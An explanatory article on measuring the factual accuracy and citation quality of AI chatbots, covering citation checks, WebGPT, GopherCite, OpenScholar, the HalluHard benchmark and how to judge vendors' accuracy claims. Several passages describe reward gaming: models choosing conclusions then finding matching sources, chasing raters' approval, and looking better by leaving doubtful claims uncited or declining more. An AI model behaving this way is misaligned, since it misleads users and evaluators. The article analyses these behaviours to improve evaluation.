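A citation lets a reader verify a claim if it leads to a real source and that source supports the claim. Testers therefore check both conditions for each cited claim, and should also count how many claims have a citation.

- The **reference check** asks whether the source exists and whether details such as its title and authors are right.
- The **content check** asks whether the source supports the claim.
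- The **citation share** is the proportion of the answer's claims that carry a citation.

Fan and colleagues give an example that passes the first check and fails the second. A model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only confirmed that the paper exists would miss the error.

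Here is how the three measures work on an answer about warfarin with five claims.

| Claim | Reference check | Content check |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen may increase the risk of bleeding | Pass | Pass |
| Drugs like ibuprofen can irritate the gut | Pass | Pass |
| Paracetamol is safe with warfarin at any dose | Pass | Fail (the NHS advises the lowest dose that controls the pain) |
| One in ten people on warfarin takes ibuprofen | Fail (the study is invented) | Fail |
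| Ibuprofen makes platelets clump less | No citation | No citation |

The citation share is 4 of 5, or 80%. Of the four cited claims, three pass the reference check and two pass both checks. The fifth claim is true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the answer. A tester who measures only cited claims would give this answer 50%. Deleting the citations from the third and fourth claims would raise that to 100% without making the answer more accurate. The share of all claims with a supporting source is harder to manipulate, since it is 40% with or without those two citations.

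Like the claim checks described earlier, these measure support, not truth.

### Citation training from WebGPT to OpenScholar

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, which it then used to write an answer. It was first trained to imitate people using the same browser. The researchers then had people compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on their choices. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

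The quotations made this training practical because someone comparing two explanations of how vaccines work can read a few saved passages much faster than they can research the subject.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that attached an exact quotation to each answer. The software allowed the model to quote only text that appeared in the retrieved pages, so it could not invent quotations. It still had to learn through training to choose quotations that supported its answers. Human raters found 80% of the answers plausible and supported on one set of factual questions and 67% on questions from a Reddit forum. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

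OpenScholar applies retrieval to scientific literature. Asai, He and colleagues first released it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, and a second model re-ranks the passages. The language model then drafts an answer with citations, criticises it, searches for missing information and revises. The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on revised answers generated this way.

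When GPT-4o cited papers without retrieval, it fabricated 78% to 90% of its references. OpenScholar largely avoids this because it cites passages it has retrieved. Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts 51% of the time when it used a small language model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Length and thoroughness probably account for part of the preference for OpenScholar, since a busy expert writes less than a model does.

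AWA-RL shows how a trainer can put citations into the reward directly. A model judge scores whether the cited passages contain all the facts needed for the answer and subtracts points for irrelevant ones, so that the model can't win by citing everything it found. The program standardises each part of the reward within the group of attempts and combines them:

advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × needed facts cited − 1 × irrelevant citations

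Finding the right evidence therefore counts for more than giving the right answer. An agent that retrieves the right pages but draws the wrong conclusion still learns that its search was good. The judge needs a list of the supporting facts for each question. Test sets such as HotpotQA include these lists, but ordinary questions from users don't come with them.

### Citations added after the answer

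A citation can pass both checks even though the source had no influence on the answer. The model may have written the warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin from its training data, then searched for a page that supported it.

Some systems deliberately add citations to statements they have already written. At the end of OpenScholar's procedure, the model looks for statements that need a citation but don't have one, and cites a suitable passage from those it has retrieved. This helps the reader, since the passage does support the statement.

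Training can accidentally encourage the same behaviour. If a reward depends on whether the cited page supports the claim, a model can earn it either by reading pages and drawing a conclusion or by choosing a conclusion and finding a page to match. The second method is dangerous when the model's first answer is wrong, because almost any claim has a web page that supports it. Nakano and colleagues raised this concern about WebGPT, which had an incentive to pick sources that its raters would find convincing, whether or not those sources fairly represented the evidence.

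Some evidence suggests that models often answer correctly without citing the right source. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports on CiteVQA, a test with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents that average about 41 pages. A model has to point to the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the stricter measure, and the best freely available one scored 22.5.

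Some of these failures surely come from trouble locating things on a page rather than from answering from memory. Scores were highest for academic papers with standard layouts and lowest for newspapers and magazines. Still, when a model gives the right answer but cites the wrong page, the answer can't have come from the cited page.

A developer can check whether a model depends on its sources by changing them. If the retrieved page allows six tablets a day, the developer can edit a copy to allow five and ask again. A model that still answers "six" and cites the edited page is using its memory. Removing the page also works. CiteVQA used removal to build its benchmark, taking out one document at a time to see whether a model could still answer the question. Neither test is proof for a single question, since a model might reasonably distrust an altered page, but a pattern over a few hundred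 questions would be informative.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, released in February 2026, applies both citation checks to whole conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, for three turns in all. Each request includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

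Fan and colleagues chose subjects on which little has been written. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The rates below are therefore higher than a typical user would see.

Checking a claim works much as it does for other long answers, but the judge reads the full cited source, including PDFs, instead of a short extract from the search results. It can search up to five times before deciding. For the first three subjects, the rate is the share of sampled claims that fail either check. Programming answers rarely have citations, so their rate is the share of answers that contain any invented package, import or function.

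| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the gain came almost entirely from research and medicine. Search made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Opus on programming. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

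The separate results for research questions show which errors search fixes. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the overall rates, and covers only claims whose reference was correct.

| | Fails reference check | Fails content check | Unsupported although the reference is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
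| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

Reference failures include citations to papers that don't exist and citations that get a real paper's details wrong. Search removed most of these failures for both models. But when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper correctly, the paper still didn't support the claim about half the time. A user who clicks a few links and finds that they all work could easily trust the answer too much.

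Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are repeated across the web, while the details of a paper appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from their search results, so they may have been describing papers from their abstracts. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap in their scores. If so, Opus scored better partly by citing sources it could read. That is sensible, although a researcher might have preferred the original papers.

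Errors also carried over between turns. In the subjects that require citations, later answers had higher error rates than earlier ones, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. The model's input at each turn includes the whole conversation, along with its own mistakes. A developer could reduce this problem by checking references after every turn and removing the bad ones before the model continues. In programming, error rates fell in later answers, probably because the questions became narrower as the conversation went on.

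More reasoning didn't always help. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason longer also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models were more likely to decline when asked about an artwork or paper that didn't exist than about a real but obscure one. Fan and colleagues think that a model has seen enough traces of the obscure item to make a guess worthwhile. If so, a search is most useful for real but obscure subjects, and a model may not detect that it needs one.

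The judge considers only claims that come with a reference, so a model that leaves its doubtful claims uncited would look better than it is. The researchers also checked at most five claims per answer, and argue that this keeps a model from gaining by writing less. The limit does keep long answers from dominating the total, but a model that makes only a few safe claims would still get a low hallucination rate. Researchers should therefore report the citation share and some measure of completeness alongside that rate.

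The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of reference checks and 87.9% of content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. This comparison covered only about 120 claims, all on research questions, and took around 10 hours. An error rate of about one in eight content checks is too high to trust a single verdict, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 84% and 30%.

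### Disputed sources and missing qualifications

Retrieval can show what sources claim, but it can't by itself settle a disagreement between them. If one trial finds that a drug prevents migraines and another finds no effect, a model can pass both checks by citing either one. Counting the pages that support each claim doesn't help much, because many of them may have copied the same press release. The model would have to compare the size and quality of the trials, or report that they disagree, but a citation score doesn't reward it for doing either.

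GopherCite had a simpler version of the problem. The system could support the claim that Red Bull gives you wings by quoting the company's slogan. The quotation was real and matched the answer, so checking one against the other would not have caught the mistake.

A summary can also change a source's meaning by leaving something out. According to the NHS, paracetamol is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain. If a model writes "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin" and cites the NHS, a judge may well accept the claim because the page describes paracetamol as safe. But someone who relies on the claim and takes the maximum dose every day for a month is not following the NHS's advice.

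Medical and scientific sources often include such conditions. A finding may apply only to adults, to mice, or to the 40 people who finished the trial. Splitting an answer into atomic claims makes a missing condition harder to notice, because the judge checks whether a passage agrees with each claim, not what else the passage says. One remedy is for the judge to first list the conditions the source attaches to the statement, then fail the claim if it omits one that would change what the reader does. For the paracetamol answer, that list would include the dose.

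## Judging whether a released model is more accurate

A pharmacy chain that runs a chatbot will eventually have to decide whether to switch to a new model. The developer will probably say that the new model makes fewer errors, but its figures may come from questions unlike those the chain's customers ask. The chain can check by asking both models the same set of customer questions.

### Running the comparison

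1. Draw a random sample of questions from recent customer conversations and remove personal details. Don't pick the ones that staff remember, because those are likely to be the old model's worst failures.
2. Give both models the same instructions, documents, search tools and reasoning setting, and run them in the same week.
3. Before anyone sees the answers, decide what counts as an error, how serious each kind is, and which facts an answer must include.
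4. Shuffle the answers and hide the models' names, so that graders can't favour the model they expect to win.
5. Record each answer's errors and omissions, and whether the model declined.

A model's accuracy should be tested at the reasoning setting customers will get. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest settings, because most usage happens there, but measured capabilities at the highest. Results from the highest setting may be better than what a typical user sees.

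The rules in step 3 have to cover awkward cases. OpenAI's post announcing GPT-5.5 Instant, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), shows the model checking a user's algebra. The model first calls the work correct, then finds that the solution fails and gives the right one. Graders might disagree about whether to count the opening as a false claim, since the answer later corrects it.

Weighting errors by harm can change the result. Suppose each model answers 440 questions. The old one makes 40 minor errors and 4 dangerous ones, and the new one makes 15 minor errors and 7 dangerous ones. The total halves, from 44 to 22. But if a dangerous error counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total rises from 80 to 85. The difference between four and seven dangerous errors is too small to show that the new model is more dangerous, so the chain would need to test both models on more questions where a mistake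 could hurt someone.

A new model can also appear more accurate because it declines more often. Suppose the old model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while the new one answers only 80 of them and gets 4 wrong. The error rate among answers falls from 10% to 5%. If the old model also got 4 of those 80 wrong, the new model is no more accurate on the questions it answers. It avoided six errors by declining 20 questions, 14 of which the old model got right. Declining them is an improvement only for someone whose confidence threshold is above 70%. If both models state their confidence, the tester can use the error-coverage curves described earlier to compare them at equal coverage.

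### How many answers the test needs

Suppose 10% of the old model's answers contain an error, and the chain wants to be able to detect a fall to 5%. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the models were equally accurate, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if the fall is real, the test would detect it 80% of the time. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

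n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for this significance level and power. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430. A slightly more careful formula gives 435, so 440 is a sensible target.

| Share of answers with an error | Answers needed per model |
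|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 80 |
| 20% → 10% | 200 |
| 10% → 5% | 440 |
| 2% → 1% | 2,300 |
| 10% → 8% | 3,200 |

Studying a rare error or a small improvement takes many answers. A tester who tries 50 questions and sees errors fall from five to three has almost no evidence that the newer model is more accurate.

These figures treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. When both models answer the same questions, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got wrong and the other didn't. Suppose the old model has an error rate of 10% and the new one 5%, and both fail on the same 3.5% of questions. The old model alone then fails on 6.5% and the new one alone on 1.5%, so about 250 questions are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the technical report on that model, uses this test to compare how often models produce disallowed content, but its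 text reports no such test for factual errors.

### Why forty claims are not forty observations

Errors within an answer tend to occur together. If a model confuses two medicines with similar names, it may get the dose, the side effects and the interactions wrong because of that one mistake. Checking 40 claims in each of 11 answers therefore usually gives less information about a model's accuracy than checking 440 claims from separate answers.

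Let m be the number of claims in an answer and ρ (rho) the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if an error in one claim makes the others no more likely to be wrong, and 1 if all the claims are right or wrong together. The answer then carries about as much information as this many independent claims:

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If an answer contains 40 claims with a correlation of 0.1 between them, they are equivalent to 40/4.9, or about 8, independent claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 3. The 440 claims from 11 answers would be equivalent to about 90 independent claims at a correlation of 0.1 and about 35 at 0.3.

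The simplest solution is to count answers that contain an error rather than individual claims. A tester who wants a claim-level rate can estimate its margin of error by resampling whole answers. A program randomly draws as many answers as were in the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin. The same problem arises with several answers from one conversation, since a model may repeat its earlier mistakes.

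### OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.5 Instant

When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, it reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

The system card describes three sets of prompts. The first, which OpenAI calls its primary set, represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second contains conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A language model with web access looked for errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. The announcement includes figures from the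 second and third sets but none from the primary one.

| Part of a fair comparison | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Questions from real use | The first two sets reflect real conversations, but all three favour difficult cases |
| Same tools and settings | Not stated |
| Graders who don't know the model | An automatic grader, with no mention of hiding which model wrote each answer |
| Weighting by harm | None, though one set contains only high-stakes prompts |
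| Omissions | Not counted in this test |
| Equal coverage | No figures for how often each model declined |

The announcement doesn't give the error rate before the improvement. The card shows error rates only in a chart, and its text doesn't state the number of prompts. A fall of 52.5% could take the rate from 20% of claims to 9.5%, which would remove 105 false claims per thousand, or from 2% to 0.95%, which would remove about 10. OpenAI also warns that error rates on such difficult prompts don't show how often ordinary users encounter errors.

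Shorter answers are probably not the main explanation for the "fewer hallucinated claims", although that phrase could also refer to a count, which would fall if answers became shorter. The post describes the new model's answers as more concise, but on HealthBench, the test of health answers, they were about 11% longer than the old model's.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because OpenAI's card doesn't include the prompts or the graded answers. They could put their own questions to both models, but only during the three months that OpenAI kept GPT-5.3 Instant available to paid users before retiring it. Anyone who may want to compare the models this way should save the old model's answers while it is available, then have the same people grade both sets together.

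The claim is still some evidence of progress. A fall of more than half would be unlikely to arise by chance in a large test, and OpenAI reports improvement on all three sets. But the pharmacy chain can't work out from the claim how many errors its customers would see.

### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A developer can measure accuracy by the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain an error, and the two may improve by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the larger model released in April, reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the new model making more claims per answer.

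The 23% can't literally be an increase in the share of correct claims if more than about 81% of the older model's claims were already correct, because the new share would exceed 100%. It probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%. If the older model made 10 claims per answer, 5% of them were false, and errors were independent, about 40% of its answers would contain at least one false claim. If the new model made 12.5 claims per answer and 3.85% of them were false, about 39% of its answers would, so someone who reads a whole answer before acting on it would notice little difference.

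Aigazine, a website that summarised an earlier OpenAI card, gives error rates for two older models. The share of claims that were wrong fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the share of answers with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. The same release could therefore be advertised as cutting errors by 47% or by 34%, depending on the measure. Confirming the fall in faulty answers would take about 1,200 answers per model.

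Readers also can't combine percentages from successive announcements. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant and found about 68% fewer answers with an error. It would be a mistake to combine this with the May figure and infer an 85% fall since GPT-5.3 Instant, because the May figure counts claims, the August figure counts answers, and the prompts may differ. The August comparison also sets a flagship model against one designed for quick replies.

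### Testing on the old model's mistakes

Conversations that users flagged are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems, but they can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and both miss 40 of the same questions. On a test of the 100 questions the old model got wrong, the new model fails only 40, so it appears to make 60% fewer errors even though the two are equally accurate. A test built from the new model's mistakes would favour the old one by the same amount.

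The bias is smaller if the flagged conversations come from many earlier models, or if the old model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. A tester can avoid the bias by using a random sample of conversations, or reduce it by including errors that users found in both models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) bases its hallucination results on conversations in which users had flagged errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. It also measured how often Astra repeated the specific error a user had flagged. This second measure favours a new model even more, because it doesn't count other errors in the same answer.

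The results for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI began adding to ChatGPT on 23 November, fit this concern. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports a large fall in hallucinations on prompts users had flagged, but error rates similar to GPT-6 Sol's on other factual questions and on medicine, law and finance. Selection could produce this pattern, as could training that fixed the flagged problems without improving accuracy more widely. Either way, the pharmacy chain should give more weight to the medical result.

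### When an update makes a model less accurate

A newer version of a model can also be less accurate. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free and Go plans on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version had higher factual error rates than the earlier one on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the rates in a chart and did not give exact figures in the text.

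Average answer length fell by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Scores on HealthBench fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and on its hardest questions from 27.2 to 22.8. These scores already account for length, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop. In November, free users got a different model under the same name, so a mid-October test of GPT-6 Luna would have covered a model they no longer had. Testers should record the date and exact version, and repeat the test after an update.

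Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. It also warns that safety scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because the prompts and graders change. A trend in a chart that combines several cards may therefore come partly from changes in the tests.

### Asking the same question every day

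A single round of questions can miss errors that come and go. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, a tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. A tester who asks once a day for seven days has a 79% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, assuming the days are independent.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used repeated questions in a study it published in October 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and annotated several chatbots' answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team used five criteria:

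- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, which includes recognising that information may be out of date
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, such as balance on questions that matter to democracy

The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

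Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. A chatbot could make the same mistake with prescription charges by telling someone in Scotland about the charge in England. A checker that looks for supporting evidence would find it, because the charge is real, but the answer is wrong for that person because prescriptions are free in Scotland. A tester can catch such errors by asking the question once for each nation and once with no location, and requiring the answer given without a location to mention the difference.

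Consistency and timeliness can conflict. A model that gives last year's benefit rate every day is consistent, but it should change its answer on the day the rate changes. The tester therefore needs to check each day's reply against a reference answer for that date, not just against the previous day's reply.

The study is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot but still cover only 22 questions. Even a chatbot that got all 22 right could fail on up to about 13% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. Full Fact published its questions, reference answers and full analysis, so outsiders can check its judgements. It plans further reports over the next year.

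### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much broader study. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages tested answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

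AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of all answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45% includes answers with correct facts but a misleading attribution, so it is not the rate of false statements.

The average also combines very different results for different products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025). If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

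The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone, and the broadcasters report some improvement since then. But the EBU cautions that its results, which come from many broadcasters, can't be compared directly with the BBC's. A change in the overall figure could come from the new countries and graders rather than from changes in the assistants.

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the study in 2026. A repeat would be easier to interpret if it kept the same broadcasters and grading rules, but it would need new questions because news goes out of date. Detecting a fall in major accuracy problems from 20% to 15% would take about 900 independent answers in each round. A study of 3,000 answers is large enough to detect that change across all four assistants together, but it has only about 750 answers for each, so it could miss a real improvement in a single assistant.
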